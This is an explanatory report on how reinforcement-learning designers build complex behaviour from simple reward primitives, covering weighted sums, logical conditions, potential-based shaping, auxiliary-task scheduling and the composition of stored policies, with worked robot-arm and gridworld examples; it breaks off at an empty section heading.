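# Building complex behaviour from simple rewards, and the designer's assumptions in the combination

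## What reward primitives are and how they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a number at each step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that maximises the total. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is attractive because the designer needs to know only how to rate attempts at a task, not how to do it. But complex behaviour is hard to rate, so most designers build the rating from simple pieces. A reward primitive is a simple reward signal for one easily measured thing, such as contact, distance or speed. A composition is any rule that combines several primitives into one training objective or one behaviour.

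Take a robot arm at a table with a cube in front of it. The arm must pick the cube up and hold it at a target height for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing reward functions, illustrates its terms with this task and a reward that adds three primitives. With a weight on each, the reward at every step is

R = w₁·reach + w₂·lift + w₃·hold

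Here *reach* rewards bringing the gripper close to the cube, *lift* rewards raising the cube, and *hold* rewards keeping it at the target. The designer picks the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

### How an agent learns from the reward

The arm's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation: given the positions of gripper, fingers and cube, which way to move and whether to open or close. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their total, with later rewards counted for less:

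G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Roy notes a rule of thumb that only about the next 1/(1−γ) steps count for much. When γ is 0.99, that is about 100 steps, or five seconds if the arm acts twenty times a second. Lowering γ to 0.9 shortens this horizon to half a second, and a reward two seconds away keeps only 1.5% of its value.

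The value function gives the return expected from a situation, or from an action in it, under a given policy. For a competent arm, the value is higher when the fingers have closed around the cube than when the gripper is still twenty centimetres away, although the arm has not yet earned any reward for lifting in either case. Many learning algorithms estimate these values and favour actions that lead to higher ones, so a reward can influence decisions made much earlier.

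The most obvious reward for the arm would be 1 when the cube has stayed up for two seconds and 0 at all other times. A reward like this, which comes only on success or another rare event, is called sparse. It is easy to state but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moving almost at random will almost never hold up a cube, and until it does, every policy gets the same reward of zero. A dense reward gives a signal at most steps. For a door-opening task, the simulation toolkit robosuite offers either a sparse reward of 1.0 when the door opens or a dense reward that adds several parts, including up to 0.25 for bringing the arm near the handle. Adding reward for intermediate progress so that the agent learns faster is called shaping. The *reach* term in the arm's reward is mostly shaping, since getting the gripper near the cube is useful only as a step towards lifting it.

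### The reward and the designer's own measure

All of this assumes that one number per step is enough to specify a task. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis generalises this assumption, holding that any goal can be described as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis is contested. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out the conditions under which it holds, while *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, argues that several kinds of task violate it. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, not that this reward is a sum of reach, lift and hold or that a designer will find it.

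*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the reward an agent learns from and the measure, called fitness, by which someone judges the agent's whole history. In this report, the designer's measure is called the task metric. For the cube, it might be the share of trials that end in a successful two-second hold. The designer wants the reward function whose trained policy scores best on the task metric. Because the reward affects that score only through learning, the best reward need not resemble the metric, as Singh and colleagues found in simulations.

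The discount factor can make an agent's return differ from its fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor is a setting of the agent and is not used to calculate fitness. If the arm takes eight seconds to lift the cube instead of three, the attempt is just as successful, but discounting makes its return smaller.

Reward code often contains both a task metric and a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants but may differ from it. *FOCUS* (2026) presents a method for training robots to act from camera images and lists the full reward for lifting a cube. Six terms have weights between 5 and 16. A seventh, the success rate, has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, so the software records this task metric but the agent learns practically nothing from it. The other six terms together form the proxy reward.

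### Four ways to combine primitives

Designers usually add reward terms together. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most reward functions written as Python code are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights. In the *FOCUS* listing, the arm gets up to 10 points for closeness to the cube, up to 8 for closing the gripper near it, 15 once the cube is more than four centimetres up, up to 7.5 from a graded version of the same height test, and up to 26 for bringing the cube close to its goal. Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the ratios mean little unless the terms share a scale. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to carry objects, keeps each of its eight terms for the transport task between 0 and 1.

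A sum also lets a high score on one primitive make up for a low score on another. An arm that grips the cube and never lifts it can still collect 18 points a step from the first two *FOCUS* terms. To prevent this, a designer can combine the primitives by logic instead. Each primitive becomes a condition that is true (1) or false (0), and multiplying the conditions gives a reward that is nonzero only when all of them are true. The *FOCUS* code for a pick-and-place task treats the arm as carrying the cube only if the fingers press on it, the fingers are sufficiently closed, the cube is off the table and the cube is within eight centimetres of the gripper. The reward for moving the cube towards its destination is zero unless all four conditions are true. A reward that requires every condition is sparse again, because an arm that meets three of the four receives no more than one that meets none.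 This is presumably why the same code adds terms for reaching and for closing the gripper that don't depend on the four conditions.

Conditions that check only the present moment cannot express "reach, then lift, then hold", because they have no memory of what happened earlier. In the pick-and-place code, this memory is a single bit that switches on once the arm has carried the cube, and the bonus for letting go at the destination requires that bit to be on. A variant in the same listing lacks the bit and gives a reward whenever the cube is in place and the gripper is open, however the cube got there. For the two-second hold, the memory would be a counter that has to reach forty consecutive steps, at twenty steps a second.

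Memory can also serve to pay for progress only once. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses this rule for picking up a block, where g is a weighted sum of components:

r_t = max(0, g_t − the highest g so far in the episode)

Under this rule, an arm gets no reward while it stays halfway up, because it sets no new record. But it also gets no reward for holding the cube at the target, and no penalty for dropping it after reaching the top. The rule suits reaching and lifting, but holding would need a separate term.

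The remaining option is to keep the rewards separate and combine the behaviours. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained separate policies for a simulated arm to reach a cube, align the grasp and lift. Each policy had its own reward, and a hand-written controller ran them in a fixed order. The controller switched from reaching to grasping when the gripper came within four centimetres of the cube. After a scripted routine had closed the fingers, it switched to lifting when both finger pads touched the cube and the cube had risen by more than five millimetres. The researchers also saved the simulator's state whenever a skill succeeded and trained the next skill from those states, so that each skill practised in the situations the previous one would leave.

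They compared this chain with a single policy trained on a summed reward, which combined a penalty for distance, a reward for new height and a bonus for success. The chain succeeded in 86% of 450 trials after about 195,000 training steps. The single policy averaged 91%, and the runs that reached the stopping criterion took about 292,000 steps. It was less dependable, with one run in fifteen failing completely, while the worst chain succeeded in 67% of trials. The chain's success rate is the product of the rates for its three links, 0.956 × 0.912 × 0.985, so each added skill is likely to lower it further. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from splitting the task, because the two systems also had different rewards, limits on movement and amounts of scripted help. Splitting the task did make the parts reusable. With the three policies frozen and a fourth trained to place the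 cube, the arm stacked one cube on another in 72% of trials.

### What the designer still has to decide

None of the four methods settles the task by itself. Applied to the arm, each leaves a set of choices open.

| Choice | Weighted sum | Logical formula | Order in time | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which primitives exist | Reach, lift and hold, or grasp as well | Conditions such as "touching" and "at target height" | Stages of the task | Skills to train |
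| How to measure each | Units and scale of every term | Threshold at which each condition becomes true | Test that completes each stage | A reward and a success test for each skill |
| Weights | Two ratios among three weights | None in a pure formula, where thresholds do similar work | Payment for each stage | Weights inside each skill's reward |
| Order | Unstated, and left to training | Unstated | Explicit | Explicit, including what follows a drop |
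| Discount factor | How much a later hold counts during reaching | How much a distant success counts | Whether the last stage matters during the first | One for each skill, over a shorter stretch |
| End of an episode | Success, a drop or a time limit | Whether the formula must hold once or throughout | Whether a drop restarts the sequence | A limit for each skill and for retries |
| What to leave out | Anything without a term | Anything without a condition | Anything no stage tests | Anything no skill's reward or test covers |

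Even the choice of how to measure a primitive can change what the agent learns. An early version of the reward that Nouri and colleagues used measured "lift" as the cube's absolute height. The agent learned to hover at an intermediate height, collecting reward at every step without finishing the task. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Nouri and colleagues then switched to rewarding only new height. *GOTT* (2026), a system for multi-fingered robot hands, rewards height only while the hand grasps the object, and caps the reward so that throwing the object upward earns nothing extra.

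The discount factor and the end of the episode can produce hovering without any change of weights. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 0.5 per step at half the target height and 1 per step at full height, with γ = 0.99. Hovering halfway forever is worth 0.5/(1−0.99) = 50, and staying at full height is worth 100, so the arm should finish the lift. But if success ends the episode with a bonus of 5, finishing is worth only about 5, and the arm does better by hovering halfway.

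Designers need to take the same care over how they treat failure. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) trains a robot hand to spin a cube. It ends the episode when the cube falls and gives the fall a weight of −100. The reward formula multiplies every term by the step length of 0.05 seconds, so the fall deducts 5 points, the same amount the hand receives for 100 steps of turning the cube at one radian per second. The hand also loses any reward it could have received in the rest of the episode. If the reward at each step were negative instead, as it is when an arm is penalised for its distance from the cube, ending the episode early could increase the total reward, and the arm might do best by crashing.

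A combined reward can also omit behaviour that matters. *HANDFUL* (2026), another system for multi-fingered hands, supplements its reach, grasp and lift rewards with penalties for excessive arm speed and for striking the table. The sum of reach, lift and hold contains neither penalty, and changing its three weights cannot add them. An arm trained on that sum might jerk about while holding the cube and still get a perfect score on a task metric that counts only successful holds.

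Researchers disagree about how to handle so many open choices. Some would use simple rewards to guide exploration but not to define the goal. Others combine solved tasks by exact rules, or write the combination as a formal specification. Critics of hand-made combinations argue that these usually contain the designer's mistakes, and one response is to search for the combination automatically or infer it from people. Others think that distance, contact and the like are the wrong primitives to use. Much of the disagreement is about what a single combined reward can express, and whether the gap between reward and intention grows as optimisation gets stronger.

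## The view that simple rewards should guide learning but not define the goal

One way to deal with so many open choices is to use simple rewards only to help the agent find successful behaviour. On this view, a separate success signal, such as the sparse reward for a two-second hold, still defines the goal. A badly chosen simple reward might then waste training time, but it should not change which behaviour training favours in the end.

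### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the classic example of what can go wrong when simple rewards define the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The learning algorithm had worked properly, because the agent earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half.

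*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent moves along a row of four positions, with a goal after the last one. Each move between positions gives −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move between positions that leads towards the goal. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. The direct route from the far end earns 106 in total. Without discounting, an agent that keeps stepping back and forth will eventually earn more than that, and it has no reason to stop.

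### Shaping that cancels out

Klassen's slides present a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ, the potential, which gives every situation a number as a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s', it receives the task reward plus

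F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving to a better situation earns a bonus, and moving back cancels it. Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1.

| Move | Task reward alone | With the naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With potential-based shaping, the loop costs 2 points, exactly what it cost before the designer added anything.

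The same cancellation happens over any sequence of moves. For three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they drop out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this telescoping sum for an episode of N steps:

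shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts. If the other added term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, this term approaches zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final situation to zero.

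Grześ gives an example of what can go wrong when final states have nonzero potentials. An agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of 0, it earns 1000γ with shaping for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it does better by choosing the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem. Grześ applies the same rule when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the agent's actions determine where it is when time runs out.

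With discounting, the shaping terms around a loop sum to nearly zero, not exactly zero, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026). If the potential is −1 where the loop starts and 0 at the goal, the agent earns about 0.06 in shaping reward from a six-step loop when γ is 0.99. But the loop also delays the shaping reward the agent will collect on its way to the goal, and discounting reduces that reward by the same 0.06.

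Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that isn't potential-based, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy. So a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can be sure that a bonus preserves the best policy only if it is potential-based. Other bonuses may still be harmless in particular tasks. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews broader families of bonus that also preserve the best policy, but only under extra assumptions about the task or with extra memory in the agent's description of it. Without an argument that the best policy is preserved, even a modest bonus carries some risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a reward the agent can collect only once can't make endless loops worthwhile, but can still change which course of action earns the most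 reward. It might, for example, lead the agent to take a detour.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by directing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

Klassen explains that the ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy. The agent would then only have to look one step ahead, because any mistake would immediately show up as a loss. But a designer who knew that function would hardly need to train the agent. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with the potential as its estimate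 of value. The potential is therefore a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is poor.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the guess matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A line of lava with a single opening lay in the way, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only the part of the grid near it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. For comparison, the researchers also tried a naive bonus, which paid for getting closer in a straight line and deducted nothing for moving away. These are the results with the larger of two fields of view, from ten runs of three million steps for each kind of reward:

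| Added reward | Final success rate | Training episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 1 |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% | 3 |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% | 0 |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 7.7% | 10 |

The naive bonus failed in the same way as the bicycle reward. It also failed in all ten runs on an easier grid, which had a wall in place of the lava. Potential-based shaping with the same straight-line distance avoided this failure but did not detectably improve on the plain success signal, presumably because straight-line distance doesn't account for where the opening is. The shortest-path potential did help, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated it from a complete map that the agent could not see, so much of the gain came from telling the agent which way to go.

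Even this potential did not help everywhere. On the easier grid with the smaller field of view, three of the ten runs that used it never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. The researchers tested one explanation, which failed, and the cause remains unknown. The straight-line potential measurably slowed learning in the same setting.

The deaths in lava are a side effect of the rule about final situations. Both potentials were negative until the end of an episode, when the rule sets them to zero, and falling into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into lava gave an immediate reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave only about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping adds the same amount either way, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn doesn't yet account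 for the rest of the episode. This matters little on a simulated grid, but a physical robot can break things during training, and the guarantee covers only the best policy.

Some recent work tries to spare the designer from writing a potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of value as the potential. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains the potential using a model that interprets images and text, and keeps a sparse reward for the goal. The potential can improve throughout training because the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time. If the model gets the agent's distance from the goal wrong, the error should slow learning but leave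 the goal unchanged, as this view recommends.

Other researchers knowingly give up the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewards web agents for progress through subgoals. It argues that the exact method is rarely practical in complex environments, where nobody knows the true potentials. Without them the exact method may be slow, but its guarantee still holds, because it applies to any potential, however inaccurate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has also relied on direct shaping without the guarantee.

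### Keeping the primitives out of the task reward

Potential-based shaping still mixes the guidance into the reward the agent learns from. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) keep the guidance separate from the task reward. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control, trains a separate policy for each primitive reward and uses those policies to gather experience for the policy for the real task.

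At every step, the software computes one reward for the task and one for each primitive. For a robot arm with two blocks on a table, the primitives include touching something, moving a block and having one block above the other. Each reward trains its own policy, so one policy learns to touch, for example, and another to move the red block. The main policy trains only on the task reward, which stays at zero until the arm has built a stack.

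The policies share their experience because training is off-policy, which means that a policy can learn from actions another policy chose. If the arm happens to stack the blocks while following the policy for moving one of them, the stacking policy can learn from that success. Each policy also practises from the situations the others leave the arm in, so it can take over from any of them.

A scheduler chooses which policy controls the arm. In the simulated experiments, an episode lasted 360 steps, or 18 seconds, and the scheduler chose at the start and again halfway through. It might run the policy for moving a block first and the stacking policy second. For each choice, it averaged the task reward that had followed over the last 50 episodes, and it favoured the choices with higher averages. This average excludes rewards for primitives, so the scheduler favours moving a block only if stacking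 tends to follow.

In this arrangement, the main policy learns to do the entire task itself, so the designer could throw the other policies away after training. This differs from the chain of skills that Nouri and colleagues built, and from other ways of combining stored policies without further training.

### Stacking, a banana and a box

Riedmiller and colleagues first had a simulated arm stack a small block on a slightly larger one, with 13 auxiliary rewards. They ran each method five times. DDPG, a standard learning algorithm that received only the sparse task reward, never learned. Another baseline, which used the same auxiliary rewards but always let the main policy control the arm, learned late and much less reliably than their own method. This suggests that training extra policies is not enough, and that those policies also need to control the arm.

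Choosing the policies at random worked on every run and took about 5,000 episodes for each of 36 simulated arms, or about 180,000 episodes and 900 hours of simulated movement in total. The learned scheduler was faster and did slightly better. Riedmiller and colleagues then replaced the small block with a banana-shaped object 12 centimetres long, without changing the auxiliary rewards. Both schedulers solved this task too, and the learned one had a clearer advantage than before. They argue that a shaped reward would have needed careful retuning for the new shape, but they did not test one.

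The hardest experiment added a box with a lid. It had 15 auxiliary tasks and four main tasks: opening the box, putting each of the two blocks in it, and putting both in. The arm received the reward for the last task only when both blocks were in the box. It mastered all four main tasks with the learned scheduler, but learned to put only one block in the box with the random scheduler. The other baselines failed. In a long task, then, it matters which primitives the agent practises and when, and the scheduler could learn this from the task reward.

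On a real robot, the method learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes over 10 hours, then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. To keep the training time practical, Riedmiller and colleagues replaced control of the nine individual joints with four simpler commands for the hand and fingers. They also made the rewards less sparse by increasing the auxiliary reward as the hand neared the block and the lifting reward as the block rose, up to 7.5 centimetres. The result shows that the method can learn quickly on hardware, but because the rewards also reflected partial progress, it is weaker evidence that the method can learn from a plain success signal.

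*What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020) more directly tests scheduling rewards against adding them together. A robot arm had to pick up a peg with a star-shaped tip and insert it into a matching hole. When the peg lay the wrong way round, the arm had to turn it, but the gripper could not rotate in the required direction while holding the peg. None of the rewards specified this turn. The researchers first averaged the rewards for the individual skills and for insertion into a single reward. The agent learned to reach the peg and push it close to the hole, but then got stuck, both in simulation and on the real robot.

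They then used the same skill rewards as auxiliary tasks, with a sparse reward for insertion. The real robot made its first successful insertion after nearly five days. After about 21 days, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the peg started the right way round and in 73% when it did not. It developed its own ways of turning the peg, such as dropping it and grasping it again. The two systems used different learning algorithms, so the scheduling may not account for the whole difference. Vezzani and colleagues accept that some other shaped reward might have worked, but each attempt to find one could have taken days or weeks.

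### What the designer still supplies

In all of these experiments, people chose the primitives, and some of their choices came close to describing the solution. One of the 13 auxiliary rewards for stacking was given when one object was entirely above another and their centres were within 10 centimetres of each other. An arm that can do this has little left to learn except to set the block down and let go. For the box, Riedmiller and colleagues added a similar reward for each block, given when the arm held it above and close to the box. Opening the lid counted as a main task, but it is also a step towards putting blocks inside. The method therefore still needs someone who can guess roughly what the agent will have to practise. The peg experiment is the best evidence that this guess can be incomplete, since the robot learned a difficult step that no reward described.

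A wrong guess is less dangerous in Scheduled Auxiliary Control than in an ordinary shaped reward, where a mistake can become part of the behaviour that earns the most. If an auxiliary reward encourages something useless, the scheduler should learn to avoid it, and the main policy never receives that reward. But this does not guarantee what the agent will learn. If no auxiliary policy ever leads to a success, the scheduler has nothing to learn from. The policies in Riedmiller and colleagues' system also share part of a neural network, so training on one reward can affect behaviour under another.

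Neither method protects against a mistake in the success signal. For stacking, the simulator checked whether the small block was touching another object but not the robot or the ground. Riedmiller and colleagues call this test a proxy. It works when the larger block is the only other object, but if there were a box on the table, a small block left on its lid would also pass. A potential-based bonus would not fix this, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is flawed.

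Doubts about the success signal can be more serious in medicine. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for learning treatment policies from patient records, objects that strict policy invariance assumes the base reward, here mortality, already defines ideal treatment. It keeps potential functions as measures of a patient's changing health but uses them to redesign the reward rather than preserve the original objective.

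## The view that solved simple tasks can be combined by exact rules

In Scheduled Auxiliary Control, the policies for touching and moving blocks only help train the main policy, and the designer can discard them afterwards. Other researchers would keep them. They think an agent should solve each simple task once, store the solution, and then handle combinations of those tasks with little or no further training. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then collect blue squares right away. Several rules for combining stored solutions come with proofs, which rest on assumptions about the environment and the rewards.

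### Why adding values fails

If the combined reward is the sum of two rewards, it is tempting to add the two value functions as well. Suppose an agent stands at a junction between two corridors. Corridor A ends in a choice between 1 unit of reward one and 1 unit of reward two. Corridor B offers no choice and gives 0.8 of each. The agent has already learned, separately, how to get as much as possible of each reward. Ignoring discounting, the values are:

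| Corridor | Best value for reward one | Best value for reward two | Sum of the values | Most the agent can get in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The sum is higher for A, even though A is the worse corridor. Each value for A holds only if the agent picks that reward at the end, and the agent can't pick both.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies agents built from several learners, each with its own reward function. Each learner reports a value for every possible action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. If the learners use Q-learning, each estimates the value of acting as well as possible for its own reward, and the agent as a whole behaves suboptimally.

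Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to taking the maximum and the sum in the wrong order. The correct value is the maximum, over actions, of a sum. Adding separately optimal values gives a sum of maxima, which is too high whenever the rewards favour different actions. This can make an agent stand still. Suppose it is one step away from two goals, each worth 1, and reaching either ends the episode. Going to a goal is worth 1, but the added values make waiting one step look worth 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is above 0.5, waiting looks better at every step.

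Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. They trained one learner for each fruit position. With γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost optimally, but it had become short-sighted and performed worse when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

Another remedy is for each learner to estimate what it will receive under the agent's actual joint policy. If the agent would take reward one at the end of corridor A, the learner for reward two should report 0, and A's total falls to 1. Russell and Zimdars showed that learners using Sarsa, an algorithm that evaluates the actions the agent really takes, arrive at the best overall policy. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for learners that all observe the full situation. But the values then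 fit only one combination of rewards, so if the designer changes the weights, the joint policy changes and the learners have to estimate their values again.

### Choosing among stored policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to make the estimates reusable. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, which can be reward primitives:

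r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

Here φ lists how much of each feature the agent gets at that step, and w lists the weights. For every stored policy π, the agent learns successor features, written ψ. These are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows π from then on. The value of that action under π is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

This addition is valid because every term describes the same policy. It also separates what the policy does from how much the designer cares about it. DeepMind's *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* gives the example of a route to work with a length of 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. With weights of −1.5 for length, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −3. If the commuter is hungry and the weight for food rises to 1, the commuter can calculate that the route is now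 worth 2 without travelling it again.

To act on a new set of weights, the agent evaluates all its stored policies under those weights. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

chosen action = the a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is the value under stored policy i. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. In the corridor example, policy 1 goes for reward one and policy 2 for reward two, and both therefore turn into corridor A. With a weight of 1 on each reward, the agent compares these values at the junction:

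| First move | Then follow policy 1 | Then follow policy 2 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into A | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Into B | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.6 |

The rule picks B, although neither stored policy would have gone there. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from any starting situation. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the guarantee does not depend on successor features. With successor features, evaluating old policies on a new task takes little computation.

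An agent that does no worse than its stored policies can still fall short of the best possible result. Suppose corridor B now ends in a choice as well, between 0.8 of each reward, 0.9 of reward one alone and 0.9 of reward two alone. Each stored policy would take the 0.9 of its own reward, so B scores 0.9 and A still scores 1. The agent enters A and gets 1, when it could have got 1.6 in B. DeepMind's commuter has the same limitation, and will never visit one café and then the other without already knowing a policy that connects them.

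Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the new policy can fall short of the best one. With exact values, the shortfall is at most

2/(1−γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest weights the agent has trained on)

This fits the intuition that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved. But the limit is loose. In the original corridor example the distance is 1, and when γ is 0.9 the formula allows a shortfall of more than 22, although the agent can lose at most 1.6.

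In practice the method did much better than such a bound would suggest. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also improved on 8 others it had never practised. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the primitives for the new tasks.

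In DeepMind's test on a grid of coffee and food items, an agent learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. The rule then combined these policies for a new task, collecting coffee while avoiding food. The agent behaved reasonably at once, although it had never practised avoiding anything, and further training could still improve its behaviour.

Later work extended the approach to rewards that no weighting of the features reproduces exactly, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee on performance remains for them. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places successor features among the foundations of methods that aim to handle new rewards without further training. It notes that they allow immediate evaluation of a policy on any reward that is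 a weighted sum of the features, though some goals may not fit a weighted sum of the available primitives.

### Exact combination with soft values

To get the best policy for a combination, and not just one that beats the stored policies, researchers have restricted the kinds of task they combine. One line of work uses entropy-regularised learning, which charges the agent for departing from a default policy that acts partly at random. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity the agent maximises at each step as

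reward − (1/β) log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability the agent gives to its action and π₀ is the probability under the default policy. When β is large the charge is small, and learning is close to the ordinary kind.

This charge makes exact combination possible because it turns the equation for the optimal value V into a linear one. Let Z = e^(βV). If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, then

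Z(s) = average over the default policy's actions of e^(βr(s, a)) × Z(s')

where s' is the next situation. Suppose two tasks have the same rewards everywhere except in their final situations. Their Z functions then satisfy the same equation along the way, and so does any weighted sum of the two. With equal weights, the value for the combined task is

V = (1/β) log(½e^(βV₁) + ½e^(βV₂))

provided that the final rewards are combined by the same formula. This works as a soft version of OR. If V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0, the combined value is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.93 when β is 10. As β grows, it approaches 1, the larger of the two.

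Emanuel Todorov proved in 2009 that optimal values combine exactly in a class of control problems with this linear form, as *Will it Blend?* (2018) recounts. These problems can involve chance, but the noise and controls must act in the same subspace, a key restriction that Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*. Roughly, random disturbances may push a robot only in directions its motors can also push it. In *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019) proved exact combination in entropy-regularised learning when the outcome of every action is certain. They extended the result to ordinary reinforcement learning, where OR becomes a plain maximum. The requirement that the tasks share their rewards outside the goal states also appears in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided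 Bounds* (2023).

AND is harder. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues approximated it by averaging soft values, and tested soft learning on a real robot arm. Averaging has the same flaw as adding. In the corridor example, it halves both sums and leaves A ahead. But they also derived a limit on the error, which suggests that more random policies may be easier to combine. If each policy chooses almost at random at the end of corridor A, its expected reward there is only about half a unit, so the average no longer overstates A. However, each policy is then also worse at its own task.

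### AND, OR and NOT

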